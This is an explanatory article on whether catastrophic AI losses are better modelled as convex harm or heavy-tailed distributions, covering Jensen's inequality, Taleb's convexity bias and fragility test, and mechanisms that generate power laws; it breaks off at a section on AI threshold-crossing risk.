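# Should Catastrophic AI Outcomes Be Modelled as Convex or Heavy-Tailed?

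## What do "convex" and "heavy-tailed" mean?

Harm is convex when each additional unit of its cause does more damage than the one before. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones, though rare, make up much of the total. Writers on AI use both ideas to describe the risk from advanced systems, and they often conflate the two.

Much of that writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A catastrophic outcome is a loss caused by AI, ranging from mass death or the breakdown of a society's basic systems to human extinction.

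Writers on AI risk use this vocabulary loosely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes signs of "thickening tails", which is a claim about how often losses of different sizes occur. It also warns that about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP, which is a claim about how harm responds to its cause. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that researchers trying to make AI systems behave as intended must bound the worst cases under "fat-tailed" distributions. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) treats "catastrophic tail events" and "black swans" as the same thing. Calling AI harm "non-linear", "fat-tailed" or "a black swan" may therefore describe the shape of a cause-and-effect relation, the frequency of big losses, or the limits of somebody's knowledge,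 and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Convex harm

A stressor is the quantity whose increase causes harm: the speed of a car, the dose of a drug, the number of AI agents that companies deploy. The harm function H(x) gives the harm at each level x of the stressor. It is convex over a range if, for any two levels a and b in that range and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

H(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λH(a) + (1 − λ)H(b).

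The left side is the harm at a weighted average of two stressor levels, and the right side is the same weighted average of the harms at those levels. On a graph, the straight line (the chord) between any two points on the curve never lies below the curve.

Braking distance illustrates convexity. Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* reproduces the official British figures, in which braking takes 6 metres at 20 mph, 24 metres at 40 mph and 55 metres at 60 mph. The midpoint of the chord from 20 to 60 mph is 30.5 metres, which is above the 24 metres at 40 mph. The thinking distance, which the car covers before the driver reacts, is 6, 12 and 18 metres at the same speeds. Its chord midpoint is exactly 12, so that part is linear. A straight line satisfies the inequality with equality, so from here on "convex" means the strict case, where harm accelerates. Concave harm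 reverses the inequality, and each further unit adds less than the last. "Non-linear" covers both, so it doesn't specify whether harm is speeding up or levelling off.

If zero stress does no harm, setting a = 0 in the inequality gives H(nz) ≥ nH(z), so one shock of size nz does at least as much harm as n shocks of size z. Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, compares a car that hits a wall once at 50 mph with one that hits it ten times at 5 mph. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so the single impact has ten times the total energy of the ten small ones.

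Convexity usually holds only over a range. Damage to a coffee cup grows faster and faster as the knocks get harder, until the cup breaks. After that, a harder knock does no extra damage. The harm function is therefore convex in the middle but concave near the top, where it flattens. Where harm is convex, uncertainty about the stressor raises the expected harm above the harm at the stressor's average level. This gap is called convexity bias.

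Taleb's work also describes accelerating harm as "concave", because it plots payoffs as option traders do, with losses below zero. On such a plot, accelerating harm bends downwards. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, therefore write their condition for a fragile object as Π(nz) < nΠ(z), up to the level at which the object breaks. With H = −Π this becomes H(nz) > nH(z), the convex case above. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, explain in a footnote that a harm function is convex when harm is counted as positive and concave when it is counted as negative. From here on, harm counts as positive, so Taleb's "concave" exposures, and the "fragile" things that have them, are cases of convex harm. His advice to be "convex" to rare events means taking a position that gains from extremes.

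### Heavy-tailed losses

Convexity is a property of a function and doesn't require randomness, whereas a heavy tail is a property of a probability distribution. Let P(X > x) be the chance that a loss X exceeds x. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines X as heavy-tailed if the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) grows without bound as x increases, for every positive μ. This means the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. All other distributions are thin-tailed ("light-tailed" in the textbook). Human height is thin-tailed, since most American men are within ten inches of the average. Personal wealth, by contrast, differs between people by orders of magnitude.

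The best-known heavy tail is the power law, in which, for large x,

P(X > x) = C · x^(−α).

C is a constant and α is the tail index; a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the size of the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, no matter how large the loss already is. A power law with α = 2 that starts at 1 exceeds 10 once in 100 draws on average and 20 once in 400. An exponential distribution with mean 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million.

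When α is small, a power law's mean and variance can be infinite. The mean of a non-negative loss equals the area under the curve P(X > x). For a power law, the area up to a point T grows without bound, like T^(1−α) if α is below 1 and like log T if α equals 1, so **the mean is infinite when α ≤ 1**. The mean of the squared loss is the area under 2x · P(X > x). The extra factor of x raises the threshold for α by one, so **the variance is infinite when α ≤ 2**.

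Any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average need not settle as the sample grows. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, suggest drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and taking their reciprocals, which produces a power law with tail index 1. In their plot of 1,000 draws, the running average drifts upwards, while the running average of exponential draws approaches the true mean. They also compute the chance that the largest value in a sample is at least twice the second largest. For the power law, it is one half at every sample size. For the normal distribution, it is 23% with ten observations and 0.2% with a hundred.

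A distribution of losses can have an infinite mean only if losses are unlimited, and real losses have a ceiling. As *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes, any distribution with a largest possible value is formally thin-tailed. A death toll can't exceed the population, so strictly speaking no death toll is heavy-tailed. In practice, people call losses heavy-tailed if their distribution falls off like a heavy tail across the range that matters, up to somewhere near the ceiling, and that is the useful sense here. The mean is then finite, but for a power law with α below 1 it depends mostly on where the ceiling lies.

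These terms vary by field, and Nair and colleagues warn that five people from different communities are likely to give five different definitions. Cooke and colleagues use "fat-tailed" and "heavy-tailed" as synonyms. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, applies "thick tails" to any distribution with more extreme values than the normal, reserves "fat tails" for power laws and other extreme cases, and avoids "heavy" and "long" altogether. In technical use, a loss distribution is "long-tailed" if a loss that has passed a very high level is almost certain to exceed that level by any fixed further amount. In business writing, the "long tail" has an unrelated meaning, the many products that each sell a little.

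These differences can change how a distribution is classified. The exponential is thick-tailed by Taleb's definition but thin-tailed by the textbook's. The lognormal, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, is heavy-tailed in the textbook sense, but it is not a power law, and its mean and variance are both finite. Below, "heavy-tailed" always has the textbook meaning, with the allowance for a ceiling, and "power law" refers to the narrower claim.

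### Four combinations

A harm function can be linear or convex, and the losses can be thin-tailed or heavy-tailed. All four pairings occur in ordinary life.

| | Thin-tailed losses | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear harm** | Deaths from ladder falls, by number of climbs | Earthquake damage, if proportional to energy released |
| **Convex harm** | Braking distance, by speed | Hurricane damage, by wind speed |

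Braking distance is convex in speed, but it has no heavy tail because speed has a practical limit. If nobody drives faster than 70 mph, then on the Highway Code's figures no car needs more than 75 metres to brake, however steeply braking distance rises with speed.

Earthquakes show the reverse, a heavy tail with a linear harm function. If we assume for simplicity that damage is a fixed multiple of the energy released, the harm function is a straight line and damage has the same tail index as energy. Radiated energy is proportional to seismic moment, the standard measure of a quake's size, so *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) gives the two the same power-law exponent. *The Mean/Max Statistic in Extreme Value Analysis* (2016) puts the tail index at about 0.65. Doubling an energy threshold therefore reduces the number of quakes above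 it to about 64%, and raising it tenfold reduces the number to about 22%. An index below 1 also implies an infinite mean, which is physically impossible, so the tail must eventually fall off faster, as *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019) points out. The 2016 analysis found no sign of a cut-off close to the largest quakes on record, so for practical purposes the tail is very heavy.

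Hurricanes combine the two properties. *Probabilistic Modeling of Hurricane Wind-Induced Damage in Infrastructure Systems* (2021) estimates that losses grow with roughly the 7.8th power of maximum wind speed, close to an earlier estimate of the 8th power by the economist William Nordhaus. At that rate, 10% faster winds do about twice the damage. The losses also look heavy-tailed. Before Katrina cost $91 billion in 2005, the costliest American hurricane was Andrew, at $41.5 billion (both in 2011 dollars). For the most damaging storms since 1900, with losses normalised to 2022 dollars, *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) finds a distribution roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as a lognormal would be. That supports a heavy tail but gives less support to a power law, and the twentieth-century sample has only 32 storms.

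Deaths from ladder falls, which Taleb uses as a thin-tailed contrast to epidemics, have neither property. Each fall kills at most a person or so and does not cause other falls, so twice as many climbs should cause about twice as many deaths. Yearly totals also vary little. If independent accidents killed 400 people in an average year, the standard deviation would be about 20, and a year with 800 deaths would be almost impossible.

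Where a case falls in the table depends on the choice of stressor. In ladder accidents, harm to the climber is steeply convex in the height of the fall. For earthquakes, *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) describes magnitude as a logarithm of energy, and one more unit means about 32 times the energy. Damage proportional to energy is therefore steeply convex in magnitude, while magnitude itself has a thin, exponential tail. Measuring earthquakes by energy instead would make damage linear in the stressor, but the distribution of losses would stay the same. "Convex" is thus an incomplete description unless the stressor and its unit are specified, which is easy for wind speed and hard for the capability of an AI model.

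### Sorting the claims about AI

The $100 billion scenario implies convex losses only if the multiplier grows with the size of the event. If every dollar of direct damage always cost thirty dollars of GDP, the relation would be linear. Trout and colleagues propose a mechanism for convexity in which a big enough event sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A smaller event would presumably trigger neither. Their evidence for thickening tails is that the worst incidents have become more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. That is worrying, but the worst loss on record also rises under a thin tail when use grows quickly and systems become more capable.

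Some models of AI risk start from thin tails. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models harmful events as arriving at random, each causing a random loss, and its simplest version gives those losses an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, which is not based on data, only about 1 in 22,000 harmful events would cause a loss at least ten times the average. *Dark Speculation* uses the exponential distribution as a mathematical starting point and stresses that the real loss distribution is hard to specify.

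Expert surveys often carry no information about either property. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, whose average estimate was a 21.5% chance that AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. That estimate is a single point on the curve P(X > x), and tails of any shape can pass through one point.

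For Taleb, who popularised the term, a "black swan" is a consequential event that falls outside what an observer can expect and model. A turkey's slaughter is therefore a black swan to the turkey but not to the butcher. He insists that the idea "is not about fat tails", which only make such surprises worse. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) says its field has no comprehensive definition. It starts from rare events with extremely high risk and argues that these can arise in an unchanging world if people misjudge values and probabilities. *Position* (2025), which calls for an "antifragile" approach to AI safety, uses the term for a large gap between how well a plan performs in an AI system's model of the world and how well it performs in reality. It argues that such failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that harm is convex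 or that losses are heavy-tailed, because a planner can be badly wrong about a process whose harm is linear and whose losses are thin-tailed.

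## What is convexity bias and how is it measured?

When planners don't know how large a stressor will be, they often calculate the harm at its average size. If harm is linear in the stressor, this gives the correct expected harm, because deviations above and below the average cancel. If harm is convex, the estimate is too low, because a rise above the average adds more harm than an equal fall below it removes. The convexity bias is the size of this underestimate.

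### Jensen's inequality

The Danish mathematician and engineer Johan Jensen published the general result in 1906. For a convex function H and a random stressor X with a finite average,

E[H(X)] ≥ H(E[X]),

where E[·] is the average over all possible values of X. The chord inequality that defines convexity is the special case in which X takes only two values.

Suppose harm is the square of the stressor, H(x) = x², and the stressor is either 5 or 15 with equal chance. The average stressor is 10, and the harm at 10 is 100. The possible harms are 25 and 225, which average 125. The convexity bias is the difference, 125 − 100 = 25.

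A short derivation shows what determines the size of the bias. Write μ for the average of X and σ² for its variance, the average squared distance from μ. Near μ, a smooth harm function is approximately

H(X) ≈ H(μ) + H′(μ)(X − μ) + ½H″(μ)(X − μ)².

H′ is the slope, and H″, the second derivative, measures how fast the slope changes. Now average both sides. Since X − μ averages to zero, the slope term drops out, and since (X − μ)² averages to σ²,

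E[H(X)] − H(μ) ≈ ½σ²H″(μ).

The bias is therefore about half the variance times the second derivative. In the example the variance is 25 and the second derivative is 2, so the bias is 25. The formula is exact here because a quadratic has no higher-order terms. Doubling the spread quadruples the bias to 100. A stressor of 0 or 20 still averages 10, but the average harm is 200.

For other functions the formula can be far off. If harm grows with the eighth power of the stressor, as Nordhaus estimates for hurricanes, and is again 100 at a stressor of 10, then the average harm at stressors of 5 and 15 is about 1,282, but the formula predicts 800. Mishra (2026), in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian*, proves that if the second derivative stays between m and M over the stressor's range, the bias lies between mσ²/2 and Mσ²/2. These bounds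 are close together when the curvature is nearly constant and very far apart when it varies by orders of magnitude.

Mishra also shows that the formula's error is at most one sixth of the largest third derivative times the average of |X − μ|³. If the stressor follows a power law with a tail index of 3 or less, that average is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the error. The formula also tends to underestimate the harm when the stressor is skewed towards high values and the curvature rises with the stressor.

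### From option pricing to budget deficits

The idea came to Taleb from trading options. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price. If x is the gain from trading at that price, the option pays max(x, 0), because the holder declines to trade at a loss. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average payoff is 0.5, although the payoff at the average x is zero. If x is +2 or −2, the average payoff rises to 1. In *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) calls the difference between the average payoff and the payoff at the average x the convexity bias, and notes that it grows with both the curvature of the payoff and the volatility of x.

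Interest-rate traders already used the term in a narrower sense, for the futures rate minus the forward rate. A forward rate is the rate agreed today for a loan that starts later. Traders needed forward rates to price swaps, which exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones, but could not observe them directly, so they substituted the rates implied by futures contracts. *Convexity Bias in the Pricing of Eurodollar Swaps* (Pozdnyakov and Steele, 2002) applied Jensen's inequality to 1/x and proved that, in a broad class of interest-rate models, the futures rate is never below the forward rate. This gave a theoretical basis for a discrepancy that Burghardt and Hoskins had reported in 1995. *Convexity Bias in Eurodollar Futures Prices*, also by Pozdnyakov and Steele, notes however that the bias is often negative in market data.

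Taleb and Douady extended the term "convexity bias" to any model whose inputs are uncertain. They define the bias as the model's output averaged over the possible values of an input, minus its output at the input's average value. This bias can affect estimates of AI risk that rely on single best guesses.

Their main example is a government that expects unemployment to average 9% over three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion in local currency. Unemployment over such periods has typically strayed from its average by about one percentage point. The government's model gives these deficits:

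| Unemployment | Deficit (billions) | Change from forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75 | 125 lower |
| 9% | 200 | – |
| 10% | 550 | 350 higher |

If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the expected deficit is the average of 75 and 550 billion, or 312.5 billion. The forecast is therefore 112.5 billion too low, even though the government was right about average unemployment and the model is assumed to be correct. *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, an appendix to Taleb's book *Antifragile* (2012), uses the same figures and calls the gap a "negative convexity bias", because it records deficits as negative balances.

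The figures are invented, and the two-value calculation is a simplification. If unemployment instead followed a normal distribution with the same average deviation of one point, its variance would be about 1.57 rather than 1, because some deviations would be much larger than the average. A quadratic curve through the three deficits would then give a bias of about 177 billion, more than 50% larger than the two-value result.

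### Fragility and antifragility

Convexity bias concerns the average, but an average can hide where the extra harm falls. Taleb and Douady therefore define fragility in terms of the bad tail. Counting harm as positive, their definition works as follows. Choose a centre Ω for the loss X and a threshold K well above it. Let s be the average distance of X above Ω, with every outcome below Ω counted as zero. This is a measure of spread on the bad side. Let ξ be the same average, but with every outcome below K also counted as zero. Fragility at K is the rate at which ξ changes as s changes:

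fragility at K = ∂ξ/∂s.

An object is fragile at K to the extent that harm beyond K grows when outcomes become more spread out. If X is normal, a 1% increase in the spread raises ξ by about 5% when K is two standard deviations above the centre and by about 10% when K is three above it.

In their definition, Taleb and Douady measure spread by average distance because the variance can be infinite under a heavy tail. They use ξ rather than the probability of passing K because that probability doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond K are.

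People rarely know the distribution of an object's losses, but they can often see how it responds to an outside stressor, such as how a cup responds to knocks or a house to earthquakes. Taleb and Douady call the fragility that comes from such a response "inherited". Their fragility transfer theorem assumes that the harm H(X) rises with the stressor X and that the two share the same centre. The harm is then more fragile than the stressor, at corresponding thresholds, if and only if a weighted sum of H″ over the bad side is positive. For a threshold far enough out, the weights are positive in the tail and negative close to the centre. A companion theorem shows that, for such thresholds, harm is more fragile than the stressor if it is convex in the tail and linear nearer the centre. If the stressor is normally distributed, "far enough out" means at least 1.585 standard deviations from the centre.

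Taleb and Douady thus define fragility as the sensitivity of the tail, and treat curvature as a cause of fragility and a way of detecting it. Taleb is less careful in *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature* replying to a review of his book, where he defines fragility as "an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor". The two definitions can give different results because a linear harm function passes on whatever fragility the stressor already has. An object that responds linearly to a very erratic stressor can therefore be fragile by Taleb and Douady's 2012 definition without any acceleration.

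Something is antifragile if it gains from spread. An option holder is antifragile because volatility raises the expected payoff while the loss is limited to the price of the option. Taleb and Douady require both that benefits grow with the spread and that the bad tail stays under control, so a position with convex gains but unlimited losses doesn't qualify. Taleb and West apply the idea to cancer drugs, where a doctor can choose the spread. If the benefit is convex in the dose, a dose of 120% followed by one of 80% does more good than two doses of 100%. If the benefit is concave, two equal doses are better.

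### The detection test

To test for convexity at a stressor level x, choose a step Δ and calculate

D = ½[H(x + Δ) + H(x − Δ)] − H(x).

D is zero if harm is linear and positive if harm is convex. It equals the convexity bias for a stressor that is equally likely to be Δ above or Δ below x, so D is 112.5 billion in the deficit example. Taleb and Douady also divide the average of the two outer values by a central value and check whether the ratio is above 1.

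Taleb and Douady designed the test partly for bank stress tests, in which analysts estimate a bank's losses in one or two bad scenarios. A bank might report its losses if the stock market fell by 15%. Taleb and Douady would also ask for the losses at 10% and 20%. If losses grow more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, the bank is exposed to larger falls, even if its losses at 15% look manageable.

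Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, tried the test on 12 large American banks in a scenario of near-zero economic growth from 2012 to 2016. They measured each bank's core capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The first bank ended the scenario with 1.639%. It had 0.373% when growth was one average deviation worse and 2.835% when growth was one average deviation better. These last two figures average 1.604%, so uncertainty about growth lowered the bank's ratio by only 0.035 percentage points.

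Taleb and colleagues found much larger effects when they varied credit growth, credit losses and income together. The test also ranked the banks differently from the ordinary stress test. One bank had the second-largest loss of capital in the central scenario but was only the tenth most fragile of the 12. Another ranked seventh by loss of capital and second by fragility. In the test, some banks gained slightly from uncertainty about growth, because credit losses shrank their balance sheets and so reduced the capital they needed.

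### Why the test needs no probability distribution

If harm is convex over the whole range that the stressor can reach, Jensen's inequality implies that uncertainty about the stressor raises expected harm under any distribution with a finite average. The direction of the bias therefore depends only on the harm function. Taleb makes the strongest version of this claim in his letter to *Nature*, where he writes that measuring an item's fragility doesn't require its history or statistics, only knowing whether it is "accelerating towards harm or benefit".

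Taleb and Douady add that the test tolerates errors in the harm function too, just as a faulty ruler can show that a child is growing even if it can't give the child's correct height. This holds for simple errors. Overstating every harm by the same amount leaves D unchanged, and doubling every harm doubles D without changing its sign. Errors that vary with the stressor are harder to handle because they can add or remove curvature. Taleb and colleagues therefore require that the loss distributions have a single peak, that the model's error not change sign, and that the higher-order differences not have opposite signs. Somebody with no idea of the true harm function can't check the second condition.

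The size of the bias still depends on the stressor's distribution. With H(x) = x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, but the bias was 25 for one spread and 100 for another. If the stressor had infinite variance, the expected harm would be infinite. The weights in the transfer theorem also depend on that distribution. The test can therefore show the sign of the effect and help to rank similar objects, which is the use Taleb and colleagues propose, but it can't produce an expected loss without some estimate of the spread. Taleb and Douady also claim that it outperforms standard measures of financial risk such as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small stated probability, but they don't compare them side by side.

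### Where the test breaks down

D depends on the harm function's value at only three points, so a small step can miss a jump in harm. A larger step can detect the jump without showing where it is. Suppose harm is zero below a stressor level of 10 and then jumps to 100. At x = 5, every step smaller than 5 gives D = 0, as if harm were linear, while a step of 6 gives D = 50.

The IMF exercise shows how much the size of the step matters. For one bank, the combined test gave a capital loss of 2.0 percentage points with a step of one average deviation and 12.3 points with a step of two. If the losses had been quadratic, doubling the step would have multiplied the first figure by four, to about 8.1, so they were accelerating faster than a quadratic. The same paper tested how the public debt of seven countries responded to growth shocks, and there doubling the step did multiply the results by roughly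 four, from between 0.3% and 2.1% of GDP to between 1.1% and 8.5%. Taleb and colleagues recommend repeating the test with different steps and starting points, but they concede that there is no obvious rule for when to stop.

The sign of D can also change along the curve. Harm that starts from a floor and ends at a ceiling usually follows an S-shape. Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, observes that a smooth response of this kind is convex near the floor and concave near the ceiling. Take the S-shaped function H(x) = 100/(1 + e^(−(x − 10)/2)), which runs from 0 to 100, and apply the test with a step of 2:

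| Stressor level x | Harm at x | Average harm at x − 2 and x + 2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.9 | 15.8 | +3.9 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 14 | 88.1 | 84.2 | −3.9 |

At 6, uncertainty about the stressor raises expected harm. At 14, where most of the possible damage is already done, the same uncertainty lowers expected harm, because a lower-than-expected stressor reduces harm by more than an equally higher one increases it. At the midpoint, the two effects cancel exactly for any symmetric uncertainty, however wide. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) makes the same point with a sine curve, whose Jensen gap is zero for every distribution symmetric around zero. Wide uncertainty therefore doesn't guarantee a positive bias unless the harm function is convex across the range in question.

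Measuring convexity bias requires a harm function that somebody can evaluate at x − Δ, x and x + Δ. Taleb writes in his 2018 paper that almost any measurable quantity can serve as the dose, but that "such an analysis cannot apply" if the response can't be expressed as a number. Engineers can measure harm to a cup or a bridge by experiment. For banks and public debt, Taleb and colleagues had to evaluate a model instead, and they warn that curvature in its output may be either real or a sign that the model needs refining.

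The test can also miss real fragility, which is the more dangerous mistake. Taleb and Douady acknowledge that it can't detect an error caused by omitting an important variable from the model. For example, a model of bank losses that omits forced sales could look linear at every step size while the banks were close to collapse. When nobody can evaluate the harm function, Taleb argues instead that whatever has survived many small shocks must respond convexly to large ones.

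## When does a convex response produce a heavy-tailed loss?

Whether a convex response produces a heavy-tailed loss depends on how fast harm grows and on how fast large values of the stressor become rare. With harm counted as positive, Taleb and Douady pair accelerating harm with a fat tail of losses and S-shaped harm with thin tails. This pairing is a good guide to how the loss compares with its stressor, because accelerating harm stretches out the large values, but a thin tail can still be thin after stretching.

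The two are easy to compare when harm always rises with the stressor. The loss Y = H(X) exceeds the level H(x) exactly when the stressor X exceeds x, so

P(Y > H(x)) = P(X > x).

We can write the right side as e^(−g(x)), where g measures rarity. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, g(x) = x, and for a standard normal, g(x) is roughly x²/2. By the definition of a heavy tail, the loss is heavy-tailed if H(x)/g(x) grows without bound, meaning that harm grows faster than rarity. For the loss to follow a power law with tail index α, harm has to grow like e^(g(x)/α), which is a much stronger condition.

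| Harm function | Stressor | Chance of a loss above y, for large y | Tail of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Normal | Roughly e^(−y/2) | Thin |
| x⁴ | Normal | Roughly e^(−√y/2) | Heavy, not a power law |
| e^x | Normal | Roughly e^(−(log y)²/2) | Heavy (lognormal), not a power law |
| e^(bx) | Exponential with rate λ | y^(−λ/b) | Power law, index λ/b |
| 1/x | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/y | Power law, index 1 |
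| cx | Power law, index α | Proportional to y^(−α) | Power law, index α |

### Normal stressors

Harm can be convex everywhere in the stressor and still produce a thin-tailed loss. Suppose the stressor has a standard normal distribution and harm is its square. The loss exceeds y when the stressor is above √y or below −√y, and the probability of that falls roughly like e^(−y/2). This is an exponential rate of decay, which is the boundary between thin and heavy tails. The average loss is 1. A loss of ten times the average occurs about once in 640 draws, and a loss of a hundred times the average less than once in 10^22.

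When the loss is the same stressor raised to a power k, the chance of a loss above y falls roughly like e^(−y^(2/k)/2). For k above 2, this is slower than any exponential, so the loss is heavy-tailed. The fourth power, for example, averages 3, and it exceeds ten times its average about once in 52 draws and a hundred times its average about once in 32,000.

*Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) puts such tails on a common scale. A variable has tail parameter θ if its chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as e^(−b·x^(1/θ)) for some positive constant b. The parameter is 1/2 for the normal and 1 for the exponential, and multiplying two variables adds their parameters, so the k-th power of a normal variable has parameter k/2. Every variable on this scale has a finite mean, variance and average of each higher power, whereas a power-law variable Y has an infinite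 average of Y^n once n reaches α. No power of a normal stressor, however high, can therefore produce a power law. If hurricane wind speeds had a normal tail, damage that grows with their eighth power would be heavy-tailed, but its mean and variance would be finite.

Multiplication can also produce a heavy tail without convexity in any single factor. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) uses products of thin-tailed variables as its simple example of how heavy tails arise. The product of three independent normal variables has a heavy tail, although it is linear in each of them. Vladimirova and colleagues find this effect in neural networks with normally distributed random weights. Each layer multiplies the signal by another set of weights, so the tail parameter of the units in layer ℓ is ℓ/2, and deeper layers have heavier tails. A disaster has the same structure if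 its toll is the number of people exposed times the dose times the lethality.

An exponential response grows faster than any power. If the loss is Y = e^(bX) and X is standard normal, Y is lognormal. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, put the lognormal in the same heavy-tailed class as some of the Weibull distributions that powers of a normal variable resemble. The average of Y^n is e^(n²b²/2), so every moment is finite. On logarithmic axes, a lognormal tail keeps getting steeper, unlike the straight tail of a power law. With b = 2, the slope corresponds to a tail index of about 1.9 at a thousand times the median loss and about 3.5 at a million times. Over a short range, a lognormal tail is easy to mistake for a power law.

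"Heavier" in this sense describes the far end of the distribution, which may begin only at very large losses. With b = 1, the lognormal eventually has a heavier tail than the fourth power, but it exceeds a hundred times its average only about once in 6 million draws, compared with once in 32,000 for the fourth power. The order reverses only when losses pass roughly a thousand times the average, where both probabilities are below one in a trillion. Someone interested in losses of a hundred times the average would therefore learn little from knowing which distribution is heavier in the limit.

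### Exponential stressors

An exponential stressor is on the border between light and heavy tails, so raising it to any power above 1 produces a heavy-tailed loss. But convexity alone isn't enough. Suppose harm is zero up to a stressor level of 10 and then rises in a straight line, as an insurer's payout does above a deductible. This harm function is convex, and the loss has the same exponential tail as the stressor. The function isn't strictly convex, but smoothing the corner would make it so without changing the tail.

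An exponential response to an exponential stressor produces a power law. If the stressor exceeds x with probability e^(−λx) and harm is e^(bx), the loss exceeds y when the stressor exceeds (log y)/b, and so

P(Y > y) = e^(−λ(log y)/b) = y^(−λ/b).

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists an exponential response to an exponentially distributed stressor among the simplest ways to generate a power law. Earthquakes are an example, with magnitude as the stressor and energy as the harm. An earthquake one unit higher in magnitude is about 9.5 times rarer but releases about 32 times as much energy. Because energy grows faster than rarity, the tail index is below 1.

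The calculation also covers harm that grows until someone stops it. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a model by Reed and Hughes in which groups grow exponentially and each has a constant chance of dying out per unit of time. The groups' sizes at death follow a power law. If a harm grows at rate b and people stop it at rate λ, the tail index is λ/b. With 10% daily growth and a 20% daily chance of stopping the harm, both treated as continuous rates, the index is 2. If the chance of stopping it falls to 5%, the index is 0.5 and the mean is infinite. The harm's duration has a thin tail in both cases. The mean is finite only if the stopping rate exceeds the growth rate. A fixed deadline for stopping the harm would remove the tail altogether.

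### Responses that blow up near a threshold

A stressor with a limited range can produce a heavy-tailed loss only if harm grows without bound near some point in that range. Let D be the distance between the stressor and that point, and suppose that D is uniform between 0 and 1 and harm is 1/D. The loss exceeds y when D is below 1/y, which happens with probability 1/y. This is why the reciprocals that Cooke and colleagues draw have a tail index of 1, and hence an infinite mean, even though the numbers they start from are bounded.

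Sornette, in *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization*, derives the result for any stressor whose probability density settles to a positive constant near the critical point, not just a uniform one. If harm grows like D^(−k), the tail index is 1/k, so a steeper blow-up gives a heavier tail. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, note that the reciprocal of a standard normal variable has an infinite mean for the same reason. The tail is lighter if the stressor tends to avoid the critical point. For example, if the density falls to zero in proportion to D, the tail index doubles to 2/k. If harm is −log D, it is still infinite at the critical point, but the loss has an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed.

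*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* raises the objection that this mechanism produces a power law only by assuming one. It replies that the assumption is about a physical relation between two quantities, while the result is about probabilities. The reply is fair, but the physical relation still has to be established. The whole tail depends on the response continuing to rise steeply very close to the critical point, where there are the fewest observations.

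Sornette's main example shows how such a tail can mislead. Researchers found that relative changes in the length of hospital waiting lists followed a power law, and inferred that the lists regulated themselves. But a relative change is a difference divided by the length of the list, so it becomes very large when a list is nearly empty. Freckleton and Sutherland reproduced the pattern with lists that changed at random. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) obtains the same index of 1 from a different mechanism, cascades in a sandpile whose slope slowly steepens past its point of instability.

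### Linear and concave responses

If the response is linear, the loss has the same kind of tail as the input, as in the earthquake example. If harm is cX, the constant c changes how often large losses occur but not how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. A heavy-tailed loss is therefore no evidence of a convex response.

If the stressor follows a power law, the curvature of the response changes the tail index. When the stressor X has index α and harm is X^k, the loss has index α/k. If earthquake damage grew with the 1.5th power of energy instead of in proportion to it, the index of damage would fall from 0.65 to about 0.43. A concave response makes the tail thinner. Taking the square root of the stressor doubles the index, and taking the logarithm turns the power law into an exponential tail.

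### Perrier's theorem on AI thresholds

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the threshold argument to AI. Perrier describes an AI system by a single number x, such as its degree of misalignment (how far it departs from what its developers intended). A stressor s determines which values of x are stable. Perrier suggests that s could be the computing power used in training, the system's degree of autonomy, or the strength of an attack on its safeguards, and says the right choice is an open question.

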